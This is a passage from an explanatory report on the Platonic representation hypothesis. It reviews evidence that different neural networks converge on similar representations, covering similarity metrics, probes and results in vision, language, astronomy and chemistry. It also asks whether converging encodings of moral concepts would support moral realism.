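# The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and Whether It Extends to Moral Concepts

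## What is being compared, and what moral realism claims

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks with different designs and training data come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all learning the same statistical model of reality. Neural networks are the layered programs behind today's chatbots and image-recognition systems. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took the name from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. The shadows in this analogy are the training data, which the world produces.

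The experiments in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mostly concern pictures and captions. But models that learn from human writing also encode concepts such as cruelty, fairness and wrongness. This report considers whether different models come to encode these concepts in similar ways and, if they do, whether that similarity is a sign that there are moral facts for the models to learn. Answering the second question requires ideas from machine learning and from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any of them are true.

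### Vectors and kernels

A language model is a neural network that splits a sentence into words or pieces of words, assigns each piece a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, taking the others into account. A vision model can do much the same with small patches of an image. Researchers can read the lists at any layer. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector that encodes the input there.

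In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Each layer represents each piece of text as a vector of 2,048 numbers. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors of a sentence's pieces to get one vector for the whole sentence.

Training tends to give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings, so that "cat" lies near "kitten" and far from "truck". Ramidi and Scharp (2026), who give this example in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also explain why two models can't be compared number by number. If the same algorithm is trained twice on the same data, the two vectors for "cat" will point in different directions because each run starts from random values, but the position of "cat" relative to everything else stays the same. Models also often have vectors of different lengths (4,096 numbers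 in OLMo-2 7B and 2,048 in a smaller OLMo-2 model), so their entries can't be matched up.

An invented case with only two numbers per vector makes the point. Suppose model A encodes "dog" as (0.8, 0.6), "cat" as (0.6, 0.8) and "jellyfish" as (−0.6, 0.8). Model B encodes "dog" as (−0.6, 0.8), "cat" as (−0.8, 0.6) and "jellyfish" as (−0.8, −0.6). The very numbers that stand for a jellyfish in A stand for a dog in B. Now measure similarity inside each model, by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For arrows of length one, this inner product is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In model A, dog and cat score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. In model B they score 0.96 as well, and the remaining pairs match too:

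| | dog | cat | jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 |
| **jellyfish** | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Model B is just model A turned through a quarter circle. The turn moves every arrow and leaves the angles between them alone.

A table like this, extended to all pairs of inputs, is a kernel. In the notation of Huh and colleagues, a representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector to each input, and its kernel is K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, the inner product of the vectors for inputs *i* and *j*. To compare two models, one computes a kernel for each on the same inputs and scores how well the kernels match. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities". Real kernels never match exactly. For example, two models may both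 put "dog" far from "jellyfish", while one puts it closer to "cat" and the other closer to "wolf". There are several ways to score the match, and the choice affects the result.

The same method lets researchers compare a vision model with a language model. They take captioned pictures, feed only the pictures to the vision model and only the captions to the language model, and get two tables whose rows correspond.

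However, a kernel records only how similar items are to one another, not what the items are. Without the row labels, you couldn't tell that the table above is about animals.

### Probes and concept directions

We can learn little about any one concept from a kernel over thousands of captions. To find out how a model encodes a concept such as cruelty, researchers look for a concept direction, which is a direction in the model's representation space that separates texts expressing the concept from texts that do not.

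One way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear probe. The researcher collects the model's vectors for two sets of sentences and fits a weight to each entry so that the weighted sum is high for one set and low for the other. The weights form a vector that points in the direction that best separates the two sets. For each kind of moral content, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic, then trained the probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8. A simpler method, difference-in-means, needs no fitting. It takes the average vector of the sentences that express the concept and subtracts the average vector of those that do not.

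Both methods depend heavily on the sentences used. If the moral sentences happen to be angrier than the neutral ones, the direction will partly represent anger. Small samples are also a problem, because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training sentences can separate the two sets in many ways. Reblitz-Richardson therefore redrew the training pairs 200 times to check that the direction stayed roughly the same. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model's vectors, but not that the model uses it.

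Directions from different models lie in different spaces, so the kernel method applies again. One measures the angles between directions within each model, such as the directions for harm and betrayal, and then compares the models' tables of angles.

Reblitz-Richardson's study takes its moral categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues to explain why moral codes vary so much across cultures yet share recurring themes. They trace these themes to a few innate systems of intuition. Care responds to harm, fairness to cheating, loyalty to betrayal, authority to subversion, and sanctity (or purity) to degradation. They later added liberty, which responds to oppression. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" ones,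 because they hold groups together. In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality, and a rival scheme derives seven moral domains from forms of cooperation. Reblitz-Richardson adopted the six foundations for convenience.

This psychological theory describes what people moralise about. A pamphlet that condemns slavery for its cruelty falls under care, and one that tells slaves to obey their masters falls under authority. Both count as moral content, and the theory provides no way to determine which is right.

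### Five readings of "slavery is wrong"

Moral realists think that something does decide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), all realists share only two claims: that moral claims purport to report facts, and that at least some of them are true. Many philosophers add that the facts must hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the view with this addition "robust" realism. It gives the example of a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if we all believed otherwise, but would not still be worth $1,000. Robust realists think the wrongness of slavery, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what anyone believes.

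From here on, "moral realism means robust realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what we think. This is the kind of realism at issue because it would not be very surprising if models trained on human writing picked up facts that human opinion creates, such as the price of diamonds. Robust realism does not guarantee that anyone has the moral facts right. If those facts do not depend on what we think, we could all be wrong about them, and so could every model.

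Naturalists are realists who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, the kind that scientific methods, broadly understood, can investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) makes plain that philosophers agree on very little about what "natural" means beyond that. On this reading, "slavery is wrong" reports that slavery has a certain natural property. In the crudest version, which philosophers use mainly as a simplified example, goodness is pleasure, and the sentence would presumably be about the misery that slavery causes. Wrongness can be identical to a natural property even if the word "wrong" doesn't mean the same thing as a description of that property. People used the word "water" for centuries before anyone discovered that water is H₂O, and wrongness might likewise turn out to be a property that we can already talk about but have not yet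 described in other terms. Some naturalists hold that wrongness is a natural property but doubt that there are any other terms for it.

Non-naturalists agree that the sentence is true and that its truth does not depend on our opinion. They deny that wrongness is identical with, or reducible to, any natural property. The classic argument is G. E. Moore's, from 1903. For any natural property, such as causing great suffering, a competent speaker can grant that slavery has it and still ask, without confusion, whether slavery is wrong. The same speaker could not ask without confusion whether a bachelor is unmarried. The water example weakens this argument, because whether water is H₂O was also once an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* reviews several other replies. A non-naturalist can allow that anything with slavery's natural features must be wrong,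 while denying that its wrongness is nothing more than those features.

The implications of moral realism for models depend largely on the kind of realism. Suffering is a natural property that people see and write about, and what they write ends up in training data. It is much harder to say how a non-natural property would affect that data.

Error theorists agree with realists about what the sentence means, but think it is untrue. The sentence attributes wrongness to slavery, and they think nothing has that property. The usual comparison is with atheists, who can accept that "God loves you" is a sincere assertion but think it is untrue because there is no God. An error theorist may still detest slavery and work to end it.

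Expressivists doubt that the sentence "slavery is wrong" reports anything. They think it expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of slavery or, on one of Allan Gibbard's accounts, acceptance of norms that forbid it. Expressing an attitude is different from saying that one has it. Someone who boos a singer, for example, shows dislike without stating "I dislike this singer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* uses that contrast to distinguish expressivism from the view that moral claims describe the speaker's own feelings. Expressivism has trouble explaining moral words in conditionals. Someone who says "if slavery is wrong, slaveholders owe compensation" has not disapproved of anything, yet the words seem to mean what they always mean. Early versions of the view denied that moral sentences could be true or false. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism"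 tries to justify talking as if they can be, so a present-day expressivist may agree that it is true that slavery is wrong without supposing that a moral fact in the world makes it true.

Constructivists think the sentence can be true, but they tie its truth to reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. On a Kantian version, slavery is wrong because a principle that lets some people own others could not serve as a law for all rational agents. A whole society that approved of slavery could therefore still be mistaken. Christine Korsgaard says realists think a way of reasoning about morals is correct because it tracks truths that already exist, whereas she thinks there are moral truths because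 there are correct ways of reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how to classify constructivism. John Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the term into moral theory, meant it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism, but versions that make moral truth depend on what agents would endorse fall outside robust realism.

### From converging models to moral facts

An argument that starts from converging models and ends at moral realism has to go through four steps:

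1. Differently built and trained models come to have similar kernels.
2. Their encodings of moral concepts, in particular, grow alike.
3. Those encodings represent moral facts.
4. The moral facts are the best explanation of why the encodings grew alike.

Any of these can fail while the ones above it hold. A failure would remove this argument for moral realism, but it would not refute moral realism, which never depended on neural networks.

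Measurements can help test step 1. Experimenters compare kernels across models of different size, design and training data, and try to work out how much of the match could be due to chance or shared data. Models trained on the same data could agree because they picked up the same quirks from it, so Quanta Magazine treats agreement between vision and language models as stronger evidence.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their hypothesis, that a picture can hardly convey a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument strictly holds only when each kind of data preserves all the information in the underlying events. Moral concepts seem hard to convey in pictures and unlikely to meet that condition. It could help to compare the directions that represent moral concepts across several models, with non-moral concepts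 as a control. If directions for cooking terms align across models as well as those for care and fairness, the moral result is not evidence of anything special about morality.

No similarity score can establish step 3. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection to the Platonic hypothesis in general, using a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in bad light. The state could represent dogs, in which case the horse is a mistake, or it could represent dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, in which case there is no mistake. Correlation alone can't determine which it represents. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for moral concepts. A direction that separates texts about slavery and torture from neutral ones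 might stand for wrongness, for what people condemn, or for the vocabulary of condemnation. Distinguishing these would require cases where they diverge, such as slavery in a society that approved of it, and whoever builds the test would have to decide beforehand which practices really were wrong.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at a state's function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. Tracing and altering a model's internal workings provides evidence of this kind. That evidence may not favour the realist, because a language model's basic training task is to predict text, and a state that tracks what people say about slavery succeeds at that task whether or not it tracks anything further. Ramidi and Scharp think independently trained systems do share a geometry, but they stop well short of step 3 because they reject the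 inference from convergence to a fundamental level of reality.

Step 4 raises a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the 1970s and 1980s. Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs, because given our upbringing and culture we would have held the same beliefs whether or not there were any such facts. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, since he would not have done it had he not been depraved. Applied to models, Harman's challenge is that they would have converged in the same way in a world without moral facts, as long as people had written the same things. Evidence about rival explanations therefore matters most here, especially evidence about how far shared text and shared human psychology can account for the agreement. Naturalists can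 reply, as Sturgeon did, that the wrongness of slavery is part of what moved people to write against it. This reply is harder for non-naturalists to make, because they would first have to explain how a property outside the natural order moves anyone to write.

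## The case that models converge on a shared model of reality

Most of the measurements concern step 1 of that chain, the growing similarity of kernels. Huh and colleagues claim both that kernels are growing more similar and that they are converging toward a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur, individually and together. You could accept the first claim and reject the second. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's novel, in which all happy families are alike. In their scenario, all neural networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds the claim about what that shared representation is.

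Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in a position paper and compared it to the philosophical view that science converges on the truth. Their measurements started a debate, and other researchers have since corrected the scores, repeated the comparison with larger models, and extended it to astronomy, chemistry and simulated control tasks.

### Counting shared neighbours

Much of the evidence is based on the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or neighbour overlap, which compares two models on a set of items that both can encode. Each item has *k* nearest neighbours in the first model's space and *k* in the second's. If these two sets of neighbours are S₁ and S₂, the item's score is |S₁ ∩ S₂| / k, the fraction of neighbours they share. The neighbour overlap of the two models is the average score over all items, from 0 to 1.

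In an invented example with k = 2, a vision model encodes five photographs and a language model encodes their captions. One photograph shows a wedding by the sea, but its caption, "The couple cut their cake", doesn't mention the sea.

| Photograph | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | harbour, wedding | harbour, bakery | 0.5 |
| harbour | beach, wedding | beach, bakery | 0.5 |
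| wedding | beach, harbour | bakery, kitchen | 0 |
| kitchen | bakery, wedding | bakery, wedding | 1 |
| bakery | kitchen, wedding | kitchen, wedding | 1 |

The average is 0.6, but two unrelated models would average 0.5 here, because each list contains two of only four other photographs. In general, the chance score is *k* divided by the number of other items. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 and about a thousand items, so chance was about 0.01.

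The score ignores the order within each list and everything outside it. Huh and colleagues chose it after trying centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole kernels on a scale from 0 to 1, and finding only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact distance a model places between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That defence is fair, but it limits the result to what models place close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that the link between performance and similarity appears only with neighbour overlap.

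### The 2024 experiments

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by ability and computed the average neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 pictures from Places-365, a dataset of photographs of places. Models in the abler groups shared more neighbours with one another. This may be because there are far fewer good ways to encode a photograph than bad ones.

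The 78 models are an odd sample, though. Sixty-one belong to one family, the ResNets. One of these was untrained, and the others learned from dozens of datasets, some made up of synthetic images. Unusual training data may explain part of the scatter among the weak models, rather than their weakness.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, then gave the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the images to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting ordinary web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, matched the language models best,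 as one would expect, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions, did better on a test of common sense and a set of mathematical word problems, which have little to do with vision. This would be expected if the similarity reflects a better grasp of the world, although more capable models tend to be better at everything.

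A third experiment varied the amount of detail in the captions. Huh and colleagues took very detailed descriptions of photographs and had a language model summarise each one at several lengths. Longer captions raised the overlap between language and vision models. A paragraph about a wet terrier on a pier fits far fewer photographs than the caption "a dog", so the longer text comes closer to carrying the same information as the photograph.

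The scores were low, with the highest overlap between language and vision models at about 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best match, which tends to raise scores even for unrelated models. Later work subtracts the score that shuffled pairs would get, a correction introduced in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

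Newer language models give broadly similar results. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) ran the same test on some of them in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. Against a mid-sized DINOv2, Qwen2.5 scored 0.125 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.154 with 72 billion. The score still rises with size, but slowly, since a model 24 times larger scored only about 0.03 higher. Against a large version of CLIP, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 0.21.

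### Three pressures toward agreement

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models would converge at all.

One reason to expect convergence is the number of tasks a model must perform. A representation used only to recognise dogs can discard any information that doesn't help with that. If it must also be used to judge distances and tell day from night, it has to keep more information, and fewer representations work for all three tasks than for one. Predicting text involves many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, geography or arithmetic. More data has a similar effect, since each example adds a constraint.

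Another reason for convergence is capacity. If there is a best representation for a given objective, two large networks can both get close to it, and therefore to each other, whereas small networks of different design may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations.

The last pressure toward convergence is simplicity. Deep networks tend toward simple solutions even without explicit regularization, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size. Without it, greater capacity might make models diverge, because a very large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways.

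These arguments have gaps. The capacity argument works across different training objectives only if those objectives have the same best representation, or nearly the same. The task argument shows that the range of workable representations shrinks, but not that it shrinks to one. Huh and colleagues also restrict their claim to general-purpose systems, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may need to share very little.

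Huh and colleagues reason that a model with enough data stops fitting its sample and starts fitting the process that generated it. For photographs, that process is mostly light bouncing off objects, and for text it is people writing.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

In a simplified world, Huh and colleagues can derive convergence mathematically. That world consists of a series of events, Z, and some events tend to happen close together in time, as lightning and thunder do. Let P(a, b) be the probability of finding events *a* and *b* together within a short window, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of finding each one. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the pair is

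PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

Suppose lightning and thunder each appear in 10 out of 100 windows. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 out of 100. If they appear together in 8 out of 100, their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. Unrelated events have a PMI of 0, and events that appear together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

Models have access to events only through observations such as pictures or sentences. The derivation assumes that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. Either would then be enough to identify the event.

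Now train a network on the pictures alone, using a contrastive method. The network receives pairs of pictures. Some pairs come from the same window and the rest are random draws, and the network has to tell which are which. It assigns a vector to each picture and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score, so that a high score means "these belong together". By Bayes' rule, the ideal score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair came from the same window. This works out as the PMI of the two pictures plus a constant *c*, which depends on how many genuine pairs the trainer mixed in. A network that does the job perfectly therefore satisfies

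⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c.

The left-hand side is the network's kernel. Because pictures correspond one-to-one to events, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and their PMI is the PMI of the events. A second network, trained in the same way on sentences alone, ends up with the PMI of the sentences, which is once again the PMI of the events. The two kernels are the same up to a constant, although the networks had no data in common. (There is one more condition. Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, so the events must be spread smoothly enough for their PMI table to qualify.)

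In this argument, the "reality" that the networks share is only a pattern of how often things occur together. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes the observations, not just a physical state of the world. The derivation therefore works just as well if the events are acts of speech or changes of fashion, and it cannot show whether what several models have captured exists independently of people.

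Huh and colleagues used colour to test whether something like this happens with real data. They sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from a collection of small photographs and calculated the PMI of their colours. They also took vectors for 20 colour words from language models trained on text. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions according to each source and compared the results with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to the human eye. All the arrangements were roughly the same, with red near orange in each.

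This is a striking result for the hypothesis, since a model trained on text has never processed a colour. But the models arrange colours the way people perceive them. Digital photographs record three channels because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and colour words reflect the same biology. The study therefore can't show whether the models are converging on the world or on the way people see it. The same problem will arise for moral concepts, where it is much harder to find an instrument that doesn't depend on people.

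### What the derivation leaves out

Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, not by contrastive learning. Balestriero and LeCun show that two such models could make identical, perfect predictions and still have different kernels. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the word. If you stretch all the text vectors in some direction and shrink the word vectors to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but the angles between text vectors change, and so does the kernel.

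Balestriero and LeCun prove convergence for another type of network, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is trained to give similar vectors to two inputs that count as views of the same thing, and a second part of the objective prevents it from giving every input the same vector. Suppose one such network learns from images and another from text. If the pairs of views in both cases link the same states of the world, the two networks learn the same representation, except that one may be rotated relative to the other. This theorem also assumes an idealised case, with a finite world, perfect training, a solution that is unique apart from rotation, and observations that determine the state of the world.

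Under the theorem, what a network learns depends on which pairs it is trained on. Two captions that different people wrote for one photograph describe the same scene in different words. Two fragments of a single caption also share a style, so a network trained on them will use part of its vector to encode that style, which no image model can match. Next-token prediction has the same weakness, because a passage and its continuation have the same author.

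Balestriero and LeCun tested this with a 109-million-parameter text network trained on descriptions of 940 million web images. When trained on pairs of different descriptions of the same image, the network reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2, higher than that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When trained on the same texts by next-token prediction, it reached 0.111. However, a fourth training run with a different setting reached only 0.121, and an image-captioning program wrote most of the descriptions, so visual information had already entered the text. The comparison between training methods still holds because both used the same texts.

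This result strengthens Huh and colleagues' idea that a shared world can produce a shared geometry, but weakens their idea that scale produces it, because a small network with well-chosen pairs outperformed one more than 600 times its size.

### Translation without a dictionary

All the comparisons so far need matched items, such as a picture and its caption. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares models without them. It studies text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can find similar passages. Suppose we have a million vectors from one such model and a million from another, computed from different passages, with no record of the passages. If the two models arranged meanings in unrelated ways, we could not translate between their vectors.

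Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, trains a network to convert vectors from one space to the other. The converter must produce vectors that a second network, trained to detect converted vectors, classifies as genuine. Converting a vector there and back must return roughly the original, and conversion must preserve the similarities among a batch of vectors. When Jha and colleagues dropped either of the last two requirements, the converter stopped finding the right passages altogether.

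With all of them in place, translation worked well. GTE and GTR, for example, are embedding models built on different networks. Before translation, their vectors for the same passage have a cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. After translation from GTE to GTR, the similarity is 0.75, and the correct vector is the closest of 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. Across all pairings of five text models, that success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. Some pairings were easy because three of the five models descend from the same network, BERT, and their vectors could nearly always be matched without translation. On medical records, which are very different from the encyclopedia text used for training, the success rate ranged from 1% to 100%.

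This is stronger evidence of a common structure than a neighbour overlap of 0.16, because a translator with no matched examples can rely only on the overall shape of the two clouds of vectors. But it is evidence about a narrower claim, since the "strong" Platonic hypothesis, as Jha and colleagues call it, covers only models with the same objective and the same type of data. Translation into CLIP, which learned partly from images, found the right vector at most 35% of the time, and almost never for two of the five text models. A successful translation also shows only that two models are alike, not that models become more alike as they improve.

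Balestriero and LeCun have since extended unpaired matching to images and text. They used a technique from other researchers to align DINOv2 with several text models, taking images from one set of photographs and captions from another. They then tested the aligned systems on labeling pictures from 100 categories. The right label was among the first five guesses 48% of the time with Qwen3-8B as the text model and 64% with Balestriero and LeCun's own small network, compared with 5% for random guessing.

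### Galaxies, atoms and simulated motion

Agreement between models would be better evidence of a shared model of reality if someone could check it against reality. Astronomy allows such a check because astronomers have their own estimates of galaxies' properties. In *The Platonic Universe* (2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models on galaxy images from several telescopes. Nearly all the models had learned from everyday pictures or text, not astronomy. Using linear probes on 45,000 galaxies, they measured how well each model's vectors predicted a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models generally predicted these properties better.

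They then found that models that encode more physics also agree more, as measured by neighbour overlap corrected for chance. The most telling comparison was between images of galaxies and spectra of the same galaxies. A spectrum is a row of numbers giving the brightness at each wavelength, so its raw data has almost nothing in common with a picture's. Image models that encoded more physics still shared more neighbours with a model for spectra. The trend was statistically significant, though its slope was less than a tenth of the slope for images from two different telescopes. The trend remained after adjusting for model size, which suggests that agreement depends on how much physics a model has captured.

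Borrell and colleagues also edited the models' vectors to remove the directions their probes had found for the three physical properties. Agreement fell in all 21 pairs of models they tried, but not when they removed random directions instead. This test links the agreement to physical content more directly than a correlation would.

DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, was an exception, as its larger versions usually agreed less with other models. Only 9 of its 27 comparisons went in the predicted direction, against 51 of 69 for the other families. The smaller DINOv3 models had been trained to imitate one large model, and the bigger they were, the more they resembled that model and the less they resembled models from other families. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the later tests, so the trends above describe only the remaining families. CKA showed almost no relation to physics in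 any test. An earlier version of the study, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, had presented rising neighbour overlap as support for the Platonic hypothesis. The 2026 version concludes instead that models agree about which galaxies resemble each other but not about the overall arrangement of galaxies.

In every model, the direction for mass partly aligned with the direction for redshift. Telescopes miss faint galaxies that are far away, so the distant galaxies in a catalogue tend to be bright and massive, even though distance itself does not make a galaxy heavier. The agreement between models therefore reflects how the sample was gathered as well as the galaxies in it, and models could agree perfectly on a bias in their data.

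Chemistry provides similar evidence. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven models from different groups that predict how atoms in a material push and pull on one another. They described each atom's surroundings by its similarity to a fixed set of reference cases, or anchors, much as one might locate a town by its distance from several cities. Described this way, the seven models' representations aligned, and according to Kakar, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, the shared space preserved trends from the periodic table. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) covers a wider range of models, including those for molecules, materials and proteins, and reports that they converge as their performance improves. Li and Walsh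 note that the models they compared learned from overlapping sets of chemicals, so some of the similarity may come from the data. Still, the hypothesis is most believable in domains like this one, because the laws that govern atoms do not depend on what chemists write about them.

World models, which predict what will happen next in an environment, let researchers test whether models also converge in how they represent change over time. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several world models for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope. Each combined a fixed vision model with a predictor that learned how the scene changes in response to actions. The predictors had the same design but received very different inputs. As training went on, the predictors for two of the vision models, SigLIP and MAE, came to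 share more neighbours with a reference predictor based on DINOv2.

Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors were alike only because the vision models feeding them were alike. After the first round of training, the predictors were mostly less alike than the vision models. They grew more alike again later, in several cases while becoming less like their own inputs, so at least part of the agreement came from learning to predict the same environment. In another test, the researchers joined layers from two different predictors with a small adapter, and for several pairs the combination could still plan almost as well.

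The predictor that used a ResNet never converged. Li and colleagues attributed this to its architecture, because the ResNet processes images differently from the other vision models. But it was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks. In one of them, it succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 90% for the reference model. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could say that weak models are expected to differ. Because the experiment included only one model of this kind, the results don't show which explanation is right.

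### What pictures leave out

Models have converged in domains where different kinds of data record the same thing. Images and spectra both record a galaxy, and pixels and sentences can both represent the color red. A photograph does not record a belief in the freedom of speech, and Huh and colleagues respond to that example by weakening the hypothesis. When two kinds of data carry different information, they expect models to agree only up to a limit set by the information the data share.

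That limit varies across moral concepts. A photograph of a beating shows pain and fear, so vision and language models might well agree about some of what makes an act cruel. A photograph of someone handing over money looks the same whether the money is a bribe, a gift or the repayment of a debt. Under the weakened hypothesis, vision and language models should therefore agree more about visible suffering than about bribery or broken promises. So for much of morality, comparing these models cannot rule out the influence of shared texts. Balestriero and LeCun say the problem of observations that lose information is still open.

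Their account of good training pairs raises a further difficulty, because it treats anything that varies between descriptions of a scene independently of the scene itself as noise for the network to discard. Suppose one witness to an execution calls it justice and another calls it murder. If the choice of word depends only on the witness, the moral verdict is noise. A moral realist would have to hold that verdicts depend at least partly on the scene, so that something moral remains once the differences between witnesses are discarded.

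Language models can agree about morality without learning from pictures. But their observations are then texts, so perfect learners would converge on a table of what writers mention together. Huh and colleagues accept a consequence of this when they discuss bias, where they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. If the writers of a slaveholding society regularly described slavery as natural and ordained by God, two perfect learners trained on their work would converge on that description too.

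## The case that only local or coarse structure converges

In Huh and colleagues' derivation, perfect learners end up with the same kernel. Their experiments measured only whether two models share some of each item's ten nearest neighbours, which is a weaker form of agreement. In 2026, several groups examined how much of the larger claim this evidence supports. Some concluded that models converge only on which items lie close together, others that they converge only on broad categories. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured similarity.

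### Three ways to compare two models

Neighbour overlap uses only the items closest to each other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) use every pair of items.

To compute CKA, one first centres each kernel by subtracting its row and column averages. One then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each table:

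CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖).

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. Pairs with unusually high or low similarity contribute the largest products, so the score mostly reflects the broadest contrasts in the data.

RSA, a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of items in each of two models, ranks the pairs by distance, and correlates the two rankings. The score is 1 if both models put all the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because every pair counts equally, RSA is sensitive to fine differences that hardly affect CKA.

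Suppose two models place six words along a line:

| | dog | wolf | cat | bus | van | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| **Model B** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

Both models separate animals from vehicles, but A puts "dog" next to "wolf" and B puts it next to "cat". CKA is 0.97 and RSA is 0.73. Neighbour overlap with *k* = 2 is 1, because each word's two nearest neighbours in both models are the other two words in its group. With *k* = 1 it is 0, because no word has the same nearest neighbour in both models. All four numbers are correct, so a claim that two models "agree" means little unless we know which number it is based on.

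### Why larger models can look alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Brbić recalls in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they started by asking why two random models that had never processed any data should score as at all similar.

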